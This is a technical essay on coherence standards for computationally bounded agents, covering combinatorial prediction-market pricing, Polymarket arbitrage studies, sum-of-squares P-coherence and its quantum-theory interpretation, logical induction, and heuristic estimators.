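The search first finished in time after 45 of the 63 games were over. From then on, the third market maker's average log price for the actual outcomes was better than the second's by a median of 38 per cent. For the bets that players had bought, the median improvement was 9 per cent. Both market makers received the same bets, so the gain came from working out what those bets implied about one another.

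By that stage, though, only 18 games remained, with 2^18 or 262,144 possible outcomes. A computer can list that many and apply Hanson's formula directly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that coherence improves forecasts, but weak evidence that the search can achieve it when there are too many outcomes to list. The method could quickly determine which bets were already settled by the results so far, even from the start. Kroer and colleagues used an ordinary workstation and a decade-old solver, so the same search would probably finish earlier in the tournament today.

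### A market maker with a fixed loss

Hanson's loss limit grows with the number of outcomes, but the limit of the constant log utility market maker does not. This market maker starts with a reserve C₀ and sets C so that the average of ln(C − q(ω)) over all outcomes always equals ln C₀. With two outcomes and C₀ = 100, (C − q₁)(C − q₂) = 10,000. If a trader buys 150 shares in the first outcome, C rises to 200, because 50 × 200 = 10,000. The trader pays 100 points, and the price of that outcome rises to 0.8. If the outcome happens, the market maker pays out 150 points and is down 50. It can never lose more than 100. The cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap works on the same principle.

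Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues prove in *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2026, first circulated in October 2025) that this rule doesn't avoid the computational problem. It is easy to find one outcome that satisfies a formula with two variables per clause. If somebody has bought enough shares in every clause, all the satisfying outcomes have the same price and the others together cost almost nothing. A price of 0.1999 for the outcome already found then means that there are five satisfying outcomes. Pricing is therefore at least as hard as counting them, which is #P-hard.

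Papireddygari and colleagues also give an approximation method. It requires the largest number of shares sold on any outcome and the number of outcomes with that many shares, and it samples the rest. These two numbers are easy to keep up to date for bets that a quantity, such as a share price, will fall in some interval. But the method limits only the percentage error in C, and the cost of a trade is the difference between two values of C. If C is 1,000 points, an error of 1 per cent is 10 points, which may be more than the trade should cost. Their fallback for other kinds of bet can be wrong by a factor of 64, which they say could be catastrophic for a market maker.

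### Who pays for incoherence

Polymarket, where people bet real money on elections, sport and other events, matches buyers with sellers and relies on traders looking for arbitrage, not a central program, to keep prices coherent. Suppose a share in "team A wins" costs 40 cents, "draw" costs 25 and "team B wins" costs 30. Exactly one of these will pay a dollar, so anyone who buys all three for 95 cents gains 5 cents. The sellers together lose 5 cents because they asked too little in total, even if none of them made an obvious mistake.

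Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimate that traders made about 40 million dollars from arbitrage on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. Some of it came from single markets, as in this example, and some from pairs of logically connected markets, such as "team A wins" and "team A wins by at least two goals". Comparing every combination of outcomes in two markets to find such connections takes a number of steps exponential in the markets' size, so Saguillo and colleagues considered only markets on similar topics at similar times, and used language models to identify the connections. They did not look for contradictions that involve three or more markets. The trades also carried some risk, since the price of the next share can change after a trader has bought the first.

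More recent data on basketball show much smaller sums. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, reconstructed prices from over 75 million snapshots of the offers on 173 NBA games. Within single markets, they found only seven arbitrage opportunities during play, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds. They found 290 across combinations of markets, mostly in the last minutes of a game, with a median return of about 1 per cent. In roughly three-quarters of these, a trader could buy only about 15 shares on average before the offers ran out. At a dollar or less per share, a 1 per cent return on 15 shares is at most 15 cents.

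Predictalot had to price any bet its players asked about. Polymarket lists only some of the events that people might want to bet on, and nobody there has to quote a price for the rest, so the low figures do not mean that traders have solved Predictalot's problem.

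## Coherence weakened to what can be checked quickly

Predictalot had to estimate its prices because Hanson's rule requires exact coherence over 2^63 outcomes. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini, Marco Zaffalon and colleagues proposed a weaker standard, which requires only that an agent pass a test that a computer can run quickly. An agent can meet this standard and still hold values that no probability distribution fits, if the test doesn't detect the inconsistency.

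### Gambles that cannot lose

Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, start from the theory of desirable gambles, a later form of de Finetti's betting argument. A gamble assigns a gain or loss to each possible outcome, and the agent decides which gambles to accept. Three rules matter here:

- The agent accepts every gamble that cannot lose.
- If the agent accepts some gambles, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiple of them.
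- The agent never accepts a gamble that is certain to lose.

Suppose an agent accepts a gamble that loses 0.1 on heads and wins 1 on tails, and also accepts one that wins 1 on heads and loses 0.1 on tails. By the second rule, it must be willing to pay up to 1/11 (about 0.09) for a ticket that pays 1 on tails, and to sell such a ticket for 10/11 (about 0.91). It isn't committed to buying or selling at prices in between. The theory therefore drops de Finetti's assumption that the agent will take either side of a bet at the same price. An agent that obeys the rules has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and accepts a gamble if the gamble's expected value is at least zero under all of them.

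The first rule can be hard to follow. Suppose a gamble pays 4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴, where x and y are unknown numbers. It isn't obvious whether this can be negative, but it equals

(2x² − 2y² + xy)² + (y² + 2xy)²

and a sum of squares is never negative. Deciding whether a polynomial can be negative is NP-hard in general. Deciding whether it is a sum of squares takes only polynomial time, and the method also finds the squares, which then serve as a certificate that the gamble cannot lose.

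Benavoli and colleagues therefore change the first and third rules and keep the second. The agent must accept any gamble that has a certificate of this kind, and must refuse any gamble that a certificate shows always loses. In *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019) generalise this to any efficient test and call the result P-coherence, after the complexity class P.

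Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so the new rules allow mistakes that the old ones forbid. The best-known example is 1 + x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − x²y², which is never below 26/27. Benavoli and colleagues give a full set of values for the products of x and y, up to degree six, that passes the test but assigns this polynomial a value of −31.

### Three signs

A smaller example needs only three variables, x, y and z, each of which is either 1 or −1. The agent sets the expectation of each variable to 0 and the expectation of each of the products xy, yz and xz to −1/2. The test covers squares of linear expressions, (a + bx + cy + dz)². Since x², y² and z² are always 1, multiplying out and putting in the agent's values gives

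a² + b² + c² + d² − bc − cd − bd = a² + ½[(b − c)² + (c − d)² + (b − d)²]

This is never negative, whatever a, b, c and d are, so the agent passes.

Suppose a gamble pays 1 + xy + yz + xz. If all three signs agree, it pays 4. If one sign differs from the other two, two of the products are −1 and the third is 1, so it pays 0. The payoff is never negative, so its expectation can't be negative under any probability distribution. But the agent values the gamble at 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so no distribution fits the agent's values.

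Two signs have product −1 when they differ and 1 when they match, so an expectation of −1/2 means that the agent gives probability 3/4 to their differing. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for 0.75 that pays 1 if x and y differ, and sells it similar tickets on the other two pairs. The agent pays 2.25 in total, but at most two of the three pairs can differ, so it loses at least 0.25.

With three variables, the exact coherence test has only eight cases to consider, so a weaker test is unnecessary, but with 100 variables it has 2^100. The weaker test then needs only a 101-by-101 table of the agent's values for products of two variables, with a row and column for each variable and for the constant 1. A standard calculation on this table shows whether any squared linear expression has a negative value.

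### Stronger certificates

The agent's mistake comes to light if the test also covers squares of expressions that contain products of two variables. The gamble above is such a square, since

1 + xy + yz + xz = ¼(1 + xy + yz + xz)²

Both sides are 4 when the signs agree and 0 otherwise. The stronger test requires every square to have a non-negative value, and the agent's value of −1/2 fails it.

The same kind of mistake can get past the stronger test if there are more variables. Take five signs, and suppose the agent gives the value −1/4 to each product of two different signs, 3/8 to each product of four, and 0 to every product of an odd number. These values pass the test, but they imply that each of the ten pairs differs with probability 5/8, so the expected number of differing pairs is 6.25, when five signs can have at most six. To catch this, the test must include squares of expressions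 that contain products of three variables.

Each level requires a larger table. For 100 signs, the sizes are as follows.

| Longest product in the squared expressions | Rows in the table |
| --- | --- |
| One variable | 101 |
| Two variables | 5,051 |
| Three variables | 166,751 |
| All 100 variables | About 1.3 × 10^30 |

The test in the last row is exact, because any gamble that cannot lose is the square of some gamble, which we can write as an expression in the variables if we allow enough products. But the table then has a row for each of the 2^100 cases. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (2018), finding values that pass at level ℓ, for n variables and m constraints, takes a number of steps on the order of (n + m) raised to a power proportional to ℓ, which is polynomial for any fixed level.

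For variables that can take any value in a bounded region, Benavoli and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the prices implied by the test converge to the exactly coherent ones as the level rises, under a mild condition on how the region is described. The theorem doesn't give a level that is high enough for a given margin of error.

### Pseudo-expectations

Computer scientists had already studied such values, called "pseudo-expectations", for designing algorithms. *Private graphon estimation via sum-of-squares* (2024) describes the idea as a generalisation of probability in which the numbers assigned to outcomes may be negative, provided that they pass certain low-degree tests. In the three-sign example, each of the three ways for one sign to differ from the others gets 3/8, and "all three agree" gets −1/8. These numbers add up to 1 and reproduce every value the agent stated.

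Boaz Barak and David Steurer interpret pseudo-expectations as the beliefs of a reasoner with limited computing power. Their *Sum-of-squares proofs and the quest toward optimal algorithms* (2014) requires a pseudo-expectation to give the constant 1 the value 1 and every square (up to the chosen degree) a non-negative value. They remark that these two properties capture a surprising amount of what mathematicians use about expectations when they write proofs.

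This reading depends on a duality. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026) explains that, given a set of polynomial conditions, the sum-of-squares algorithm finds either a pseudo-distribution that satisfies them or a sum-of-squares proof that they contradict one another. A pseudo-expectation can therefore contain contradictions, but none that a sum-of-squares proof of the chosen degree would reveal.

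Even for a single finite list of probabilities, P-coherence makes precise the idea of avoiding only the Dutch books that a bounded bookmaker could find. A Dutch book counts against the agent only if a certificate of a stated kind and degree shows that the bookmaker always wins. A P-incoherent agent can therefore always be shown its mistake, but there may be no short proof that an agent is incoherent in de Finetti's sense.

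This weaker coherence also allows uncertainty about facts that logic already settles, such as a digit of a large number's smaller prime factor. A pseudo-expectation can give such a fact probability 1/2, unless a low-degree proof rules that probability out. Logical induction allows the same kind of uncertainty, but its criterion applies to how an agent's beliefs develop over time.

### What is left of the averaging rule

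Pseudo-expectations are linear, meaning that the value of a sum is the sum of the values. The probabilities of incompatible events are therefore still additive, and so are the products of probability and desirability that make up Bolker's second measure, V. The averaging rule still follows as an equation, but it no longer guarantees a sensible answer because some of the weights may be negative.

Suppose the agent with the three signs has utility 1 if z equals x and 0 otherwise. It wants to know the desirability of "x equals y", which has probability 1/4 and can happen in two ways.

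| How x equals y | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three agree | −1/8 | 1 | −1/8 |
| Only z differs | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | 1/4 | | −1/8 |

Dividing −1/8 by 1/4 gives a desirability of −1/2, although no outcome has a utility below 0. The desirability of "x and y differ" is 1/2, and the weighted average of the two is (1/4 × −1/2) + (3/4 × 1/2) = 1/4, which is the agent's overall expected utility. An agent that checked only the averaging equation would therefore find nothing wrong.

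But Bolker's Averaging axiom fails, because the desirability of "x equals y", −1/2, is not between the desirabilities of its two parts, 1 and 0. An agent like this would give up a certain outcome worth 0 to avoid learning that x equals y, even though learning it could not leave the agent with less than 0.

A stronger certificate prevents this. The event "x equals y" corresponds to the square of (x + y)/2, which is 1 if the signs agree and 0 if they don't. Multiplying this square by the square of any linear expression gives the square of an expression with products of at most two variables. If the agent's values pass the test for those squares, and the event has positive probability, the agent's values conditional on the event must pass the linear test. In the example, the desirability would have to lie between 0 and 1. Each time the agent learns that two signs agree, the level of the test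 its values are guaranteed to pass drops by one, so an agent that expects to learn several such facts in succession needs to start several levels higher.

### Using the test cautiously

The bookmaker could exploit the agent with the three signs because the agent had committed to a single value for each product. If the agent knows only that the three variables are signs, the linear test allows any value from −1/2 to 4 for the gamble 1 + xy + yz + xz. A cautious agent buys only at the bottom of this range and sells only at the top, so it would accept the gamble only if paid 0.5. This is foolish, since the gamble cannot lose, but the agent only misses a free chance of winning 4. An agent that treats −1/2 as the gamble's exact value would pay up to 0.5 to take the other side, which pays either 0 or −4.

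Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the gambles the agent has accepted are coherent by the exact standard, then the buying prices derived from the weaker test are never higher than the exact ones, and the selling prices are never lower. They also define a way to update on an event described by a polynomial inequality, such as x² + y² ≤ 1, and prove that the agent's conditional buying prices are never higher than the exact ones either. An agent that uses the weaker test therefore gives up exact coherence but errs on the side of caution, with a wider gap between its buying and selling prices.

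The gap can be infinite. If x and x² both have expectation 1, then x has no variance, so x and x⁴ must both equal 1. But a test limited to polynomials of degree four allows x⁴ to have any expectation of 1 or more, so the agent would not sell x⁴ at any finite price. Benavoli and colleagues handle such cases by adding known bounds on x to the test.

They applied the method to the prices of 22 options on the S&P 500 share index on 3 October 2017. For example, an option that paid the amount by which the index exceeded 2,490 a month later had a buying price of 53.3 and a selling price of 53.8. From such pairs of prices they derived upper and lower probabilities that the index would finish above any given level, and the results matched those of the exact theory. The application is useful, but it is an easy test because the index is a single unknown number, and a polynomial in one variable that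 is never negative is always a sum of squares. Gambles that cannot lose become hard to recognise only when there are several variables.

### The claim about quantum theory

Benavoli and colleagues also use P-coherence to explain quantum theory, proposing that the theory follows from requiring that it be logically consistent and that its inferences be computable in polynomial time. This is their interpretation of a well-established mathematical formalism, and the case for P-coherence as a standard for bounded agents doesn't depend on that interpretation.

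In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, an unknown list of complex numbers describes each particle, and a gamble is a quadratic expression in those numbers, which can be written as a matrix. A gamble on one particle cannot lose if and only if its matrix has no negative eigenvalue, which is quick to check. For several particles, some gambles that cannot lose have matrices with negative eigenvalues, and recognising them all is NP-hard. Benavoli and colleagues keep the quick test as the definition of a gamble that the agent must accept. The values that a P-coherent agent can then hold correspond exactly to density matrices, which physicists use to describe quantum states.

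Entangled particles then resemble the three signs. Their measured properties are correlated in a way that separate particles with definite properties could not produce. For one entangled pair, Benavoli and colleagues construct a gamble that never pays more than 0 but has a quantum expectation of 1. They treat the CHSH experiment, a standard test of entanglement with pairs of photons, in the same way. If each photon has definite properties of its own, a certain combination of measurements cannot average more than 2, but in quantum theory the average can reach 2√2, about 2.83. On their account, the paradox arises because people apply the exact standard of coherence to a theory that meets only the weaker one.

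If they are right, something like entanglement should appear in other P-coherent theories too. One of their examples is the set of values that gives an always-positive polynomial an expectation of −31. In another, from *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence* (2019), two ordinary coins always land the same way up, but no classical common cause can explain this.

Another polynomial-time test looks for sums of squares in the real and imaginary parts of the variables, and it recognises more gambles than the quantum test. Benavoli and colleagues call it an open question why nature should use the narrower test. The question is more damaging to their argument than they suggest. Their own gamble for the entangled pair is minus a sum of squares of the broader kind, so the broader test can quickly show that it never wins. This conflicts with their claim that quantum theory's inconsistencies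 are precisely those that cannot be fixed in polynomial time.

Whether a check runs in polynomial time depends on how the size of the problem is measured. Each added two-level particle doubles the number of rows in a system's matrix, so 50 particles need about 10^15 rows. Checking the matrix takes time polynomial in the number of rows but exponential in the number of particles. Benavoli and colleagues do not claim that their two postulates single out quantum theory, since other choices of test satisfy both. They hope to derive the right choice from a further postulate, perhaps one about symmetry.

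## Probabilities for mathematical statements

Unlike ordinary coherence, P-coherence allows an agent to give probability 1/2 to a fact that logic has already settled. This makes ordinary coherence an awkward standard for reasoning about mathematics. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) uses the 10^100th decimal digit of π as an example. Nobody has computed that digit, so 1/10 seems the right probability that it is a 7, or 1/5 if all we know is that it is odd.

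But if A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent agent must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the agent must give probability 0 to its being one. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty in 1950.

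The difficulty remains even with unlimited computing time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can extend a rich enough theory to one that consistently decides every sentence. By a stronger form of the theorem, no program can answer "yes" or "no" to every sentence of arithmetic so that all theorems get "yes" and all refutable sentences get "no", even if either answer is allowed for the rest. A coherent agent gives the theorems probability 1 and the refutable sentences probability 0, so no program can compute its probabilities even to within 0.1.

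### Excusing the error or measuring it

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a logical relation should constrain an agent only once the agent has worked it out. Someone who hasn't computed the digit may give probability 1/10 to its being a 7, and must move to 0 or 1 after computing it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues object in *Logical Induction* (2016) that proposals of this kind don't tell the agent which probabilities to hold before it has a proof. An agent that hasn't computed the digit can be 97 per cent sure that it is a 7, for no reason, without breaking any rule.

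Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane keep the strict standard and measure how far an agent falls short of it by comparing the loss a bookmaker can guarantee with the size of the bets. If the digit is a 7, an agent that sells tickets paying 1 on a 7 is sure to lose 0.9 per ticket at a price of 0.1, but only 0.4 at a price of 0.6.

Ordinary statistical learning can sometimes shrink the error. An agent can estimate π by picking random points in a square and counting how many fall inside a quarter circle, which covers π/4 of the area. The agent needs only the probability of each count for each possible value of π. After 10,000 points, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.016, which makes the first decimal digit nearly certain. Each further digit takes a hundred times as many points, so an agent could not find the 10^100th digit this way. The method also helps little with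 the evidence mathematicians mostly use, which is other theorems and suspected patterns.

MacFie instead evaluates a general method for assigning probabilities over many questions, since for any single question some program will give the right answer. One can penalise each probability by the square of its distance from the truth (1 or 0). If a tenth of the statements of the form "the nth digit is a 7" are true, always answering 0.1 gives an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for always answering 0 and 0.25 for always answering 1/2. The rational method is then the one with the lowest average penalty among those that run within some time limit.

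This requires choosing which questions to average over. Judging a method by its worst question would avoid that choice, but then any method that can't solve every question exactly does best by always answering 1/2. MacFie also leaves out undecidable statements, because a bet on one would never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues need no distribution over questions, and their agent can bet on undecidable statements too.

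### A market in sentences

In *Logical Induction*, an agent posts a price each day for every sentence of a formal language, and must buy or sell shares in the sentence at that price. A share is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A slow theorem prover adds the sentences it proves to a public list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

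The traders are computer programs. On day n, each runs in time polynomial in n and outputs a trading strategy, which specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices.

Many sentences have not yet been proved or disproved, so a trader's shares have no definite value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them in every plausible world. A plausible world assigns true or false to each sentence, following the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes all the theorems listed so far true. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

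Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 0.5, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 20, the trader has risked at most 10 by then. From that day on, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 0.5 a day forever.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 0.2 and ten in B at 0.3, paying 5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10.

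An agent can make any finite number of mistakes and still satisfy the criterion. It could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still be a logical inductor, provided that it recovered afterwards. An agent violates the criterion only if a single fast method can keep making money from it without limit, whereas one Dutch book is enough to violate de Finetti's standard.

### How to set the prices

To set prices that defeat all these traders, Garrabrant and colleagues begin with a single trader. Suppose it buys 0.7 − p shares of a sentence when the price is p, selling if this number is negative. At a price of 0.7 it doesn't trade, so it cannot gain. A trader that buys one share at any price cannot gain at a price of 1, because a share is never worth more than 1.

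Such prices always exist if the strategy is continuous, meaning that a small change in prices makes only a small change in the trades. The proof uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares priced at 1 and sells only shares priced at 0. The exact prices may not be fractions, so the program searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the day's trades gain at most 2^−n in any world. The trader's gains over all days then total at most 1.

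Traders must respond continuously to prices because a sentence can refer to its own price. An example is "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5". A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 0.5 and sell otherwise would profit at every price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do nothing at some price in between. Eventually, a logical inductor prices such sentences so close to 0.5 that no permitted trader can detect which side of 0.5 the price is on.

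The program next combines all the traders into one. It lists every polynomial-time trader by pairing each possible program with each polynomial and stopping that program when it reaches the polynomial's time limit. For each trader k and each whole-number budget b, it scales down any trade that might lose more than b in some plausible world, then adds the resulting trader to the mixture on day k with weight 2^−(k+b).

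The weights are small enough that the mixture can never lose more than 2. If trader k with budget b gains G, the mixture therefore gains at least 2^−(k+b) × G − 2. The program sets prices so that the mixture gains at most 1, which means G is at most 3 × 2^(k+b). No trader can gain without limit, so the prices satisfy the criterion.

The limit can be very high, however. For trader 20 with a budget of 10, it is about 3.2 billion.

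### Where the prices end up

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6 forever. The limits are also coherent, since a trader could exploit any lasting violation of the laws of probability. The prices of theorems approach 1, and those of refutable sentences approach 0. If the axioms leave a sentence open, its price converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Together, the limits form a probability distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of the axioms.

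Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement by itself. An agent that gave every sentence probability 0 and changed it to 1 on finding a proof would also converge to the correct probabilities for theorems. The more impressive results concern the probabilities a logical inductor assigns before it has a proof.

A program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though no general proof of this exists. It might also run so slowly that the theorem prover can't prove what it outputs on input n until long after day n. A logical inductor's day-n price for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever that price was below 0.99, wait for the program to finish, collect the profit and repeat. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a fast program can write down, however long their proofs are. For "the nth digit of π is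 a 7", the price approaches 0.1 if no fast method can predict the digits better than chance.

### Expected values of uncertain quantities

An agent with preferences needs expectations as well as probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues define them for any quantity X that a formula pins down to a single value between 0 and 1, such as the output of a slow program. On day n, the expectation is the average of n prices:

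E(X) = [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/n) + P(X > 2/n) + ... + P(X > (n − 1)/n)] / n

If n = 4 and the four prices are 0.95, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.05, the prices sum to 2 and the expectation is 2/4, or 0.5. The more obvious method, multiplying the price of each interval by the value there and adding the results, could give an expectation above 1. This is because an agent that hasn't yet worked out that X has only one value may give high prices to several intervals at once.

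These expectations converge to the ordinary expectation under the limiting distribution. They also become approximately additive early enough to be useful. If a fast program lists quantities X_n, Y_n and Z_n, and the axioms prove for each n that Z_n = X_n + Y_n, then the difference between the day-n expectation of Z_n and the sum of the day-n expectations of X_n and Y_n shrinks to zero as n grows.

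The averaging rule follows approximately. Suppose utility is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V(A) be the expectation of a quantity that equals the utility if A is true and 0 otherwise. If A and B are provably incompatible, their quantities add up to the quantity for "A or B". Both V and P therefore become additive, and the error in the averaging rule shrinks to zero as long as the probability of "A or B" does not also shrink to zero. So a logical inductor with a utility of this kind satisfies Jeffrey-Bolker coherence in the limit, but may still violate it badly on any given day.

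Conditional probabilities can be especially bad early on. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an inductor that, on day 17, assigns probability 0.12 to "A and B" and 0.01 to B. Dividing the first by the second would make the probability of A given B equal to 12, so they cap such ratios at 1.

### No deadline

There is no general way to compute how long a provable sentence's price takes to get close to 1. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and output a day after which the price, if the sentence is provable, stays within that margin of 1. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof, and the other looks for a margin and a day, later than the one the program gives for that margin, on which the price is more than the margin below 1. If the sentence is provable, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't,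 its price settles below 1 and the second search succeeds. No program can decide provability in arithmetic, so the supposed program can't exist. This applies to every logical inductor.

No program that computes the day's prices in time polynomial in n can be a logical inductor against polynomial-time traders. A trader could run such a program and bet on "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5", buying if the computed price was below 0.5 and selling if it wasn't. The continuity requirement wouldn't prevent this, because the trader would compute the price before writing its strategy. It would win at least 0.5 on each bet, and it would keep its risk bounded by waiting for each bet to settle before making the next. This argument is much like Putnam's against computable versions of Solomonoff's prior.

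Admitting only faster traders, such as those that run in linear time, gives prices that take less computation but satisfy a weaker criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem. They call their own algorithm's running time "abysmal". The algorithm also cannot concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, when a decision depends on the answer.

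Later work also gives long-run guarantees. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) extends the approach to repeated decisions. Its agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that predict high rewards and prove reliable. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still defines logical induction by the absence of unbounded profit and sets no deadline for the prices to become accurate.

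### Does this make coherence tractable?

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski proposes replacing the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms with the rule that an agent may revise its expectations however it likes, as long as it isn't too easy to exploit. Demski suggests that this would bring the theory closer to dealing with logical uncertainty and computational tractability.

Logical induction helps with computability, since a logical inductor has a computable expectation on every day for any quantity of the right kind, even Chaitin's Ω. Its expectation for Ω converges, but to a number above Ω, because some programs never halt and the axioms can't prove that they don't.

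Logical induction weakens the coherence requirement, but it doesn't give a bounded agent a practical way to meet even the weaker requirement. The polynomial time limit applies to the traders, and the agent has to do more work than any of them.

Demski also concedes that if delay has some benefit, an agent of this kind might put off pressing the button forever while expecting to press it. For example, suppose pressing is worth 5 until a certain program halts and 10 afterwards, and never pressing is worth −10. The program runs forever, but this can't be proved from the axioms. The probability of "the program halts" then converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and the criterion allows that value to be 0.9. If the agent plans to press as soon as the program halts, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, more than the 5 from pressing now. So it waits, and the next day it faces the same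 choice.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable function f, the day-n price of "the program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0. Such an agent therefore comes to expect that the program won't halt within any computable time limit, while remaining 90 per cent sure that it will halt eventually. Demski accepts that these beliefs are coherent, just as believing in nonstandard numbers is consistent, but says that we might strongly object if a system we built behaved this way.

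In a review, Kosoy argues that Demski has not made the case for logical induction as a theory of preference. A full theory would have to specify the language of the propositions, explain how observations change their desirabilities, and prove something about how well the resulting agent acts. Kosoy thinks Demski believes that logical induction can do all this, "but the burden of proof is not met". This criticism seems fair, because the theorems about expectations show that an inductor's values become consistent with one another, but the example of the waiting agent shows that this isn't enough to make it choose well.

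### Listening to an honest speaker

Demski found that even an agent that has no firm opinions about arithmetic, and treats arithmetical sentences like unexamined coins, runs into these problems as soon as it listens to someone who selects which truths to report.

The usual Bayesian advice is to condition on the fact that the speaker said X, as well as on X itself. If someone has seen ten coin tosses and mentions three heads, it matters whether they would have mentioned tails. A listener who follows this advice needs beliefs about how the speaker chooses what to say.

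Suppose the listener is certain that the speaker says only true things, and gives a positive probability to every program that such a speaker might follow. One of those programs works through all the proofs in arithmetic and announces each theorem it finds. A speaker following that program eventually announces every theorem, so conditional on that program, a coherent listener must give each theorem probability 1 and each refutable sentence probability 0. If the listener's beliefs were computable, these conditional probabilities would be too, and a program could use them to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. Since no program can do that, the listener must give up at least one of certainty that the speaker is truthful, positive probability for every program the speaker might follow, coherence, and computability.

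Kosoy traces the problem to the assumption that the speaker is honest, which covers everything the speaker will ever say. In Kosoy's example, Bob asks Alice yes-or-no questions, and Carol tells Alice the answers to some questions. To use the assumption that Carol is honest, Alice would have to work out whether Carol will ever answer the question Bob just asked. A weaker assumption, that Carol is right about anything she says within the next 1,000 steps, may be manageable.

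Alice would also have to avoid simulating Bob, because simulating him is intractable. Kosoy therefore gives her an incomplete hypothesis, which predicts only some features of the world. In a variant where Carol also asks questions, Alice can learn to repeat any answer she has already heard, and can separately learn to predict Carol. But she may be unable to learn the two hypotheses together, because combining them is intractable even though each is tractable alone.

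Demski regards the time limit as a radical departure from the standard treatment. From the outside, Alice is using a sensible approximation to honesty, but she cannot conceive of perfect honesty herself. Demski would prefer an agent that could suspect a speaker of perfect honesty and still reason about it with tractable approximations. A logical inductor can do something like this by assigning a probability to "everything this speaker ever says is true" without working out all the consequences, because it doesn't have to be coherent on any particular day.

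### Estimates from incomplete arguments

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence and itself selects the patterns it relies on. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) considers a more limited task. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical quantity, such as the average output of a computation, along with any arguments supplied about it, and return an estimate. The arguments need not amount to a proof, and later ones may overturn the estimate.

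They start by presuming that two quantities are independent until an argument shows otherwise. Three random bits satisfy the earlier formula "(x or y) and (not-y or z)" with probability 1/2. Each clause is true with probability 3/4, so the first estimate for the whole formula is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. The estimate drops to 1/2 once someone points out that y appears in both clauses and always makes one of them true, so that the other depends on a single random bit.

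For a long formula, where exact counting is #P-hard, the first estimate needs only one multiplication per clause, and each further argument can improve it. This method can work where sampling fails. If 100 such clauses share no variables, multiplying immediately gives the probability that all are true, (3/4)^100 or about 3 × 10^−13, while random draws would almost never find a satisfying assignment.

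Mathematicians already reason like this. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives two examples. Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, and Terence Tao used the presumption of independence in 2012 to argue for the ABC conjecture in number theory. Neyman looks for general rules that heuristic estimates should obey, using Boolean circuits as the test case. One rule is linearity, which pseudo-expectations also satisfy. Another is that estimates should respect proofs, so if an argument proves that a quantity is at least 0.4, the estimate shouldn't be lower.

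The hard part is deciding which arguments to accept. Somebody who wanted a high estimate for a long formula could mention only the pairs of clauses that tend to be true together. Every statement would be correct, but the estimate would be too high. Christiano and colleagues describe a simple but inadequate estimator. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid uses of the presumption of independence without also accepting spurious arguments.

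*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If an estimator were given the argument about y and still output 9/16, its estimate would be predictably 1/16 too high, so it should already have output a lower value. Logical inductors have a similar property in the long run, since their current expectation of a quantity approaches their current expectation of their later expectation. The principle is hard to turn into a test for heuristic estimators. The paper also considers requiring the average error to be zero over a distribution of quantities, and finds obstacles to this in two estimation problems.

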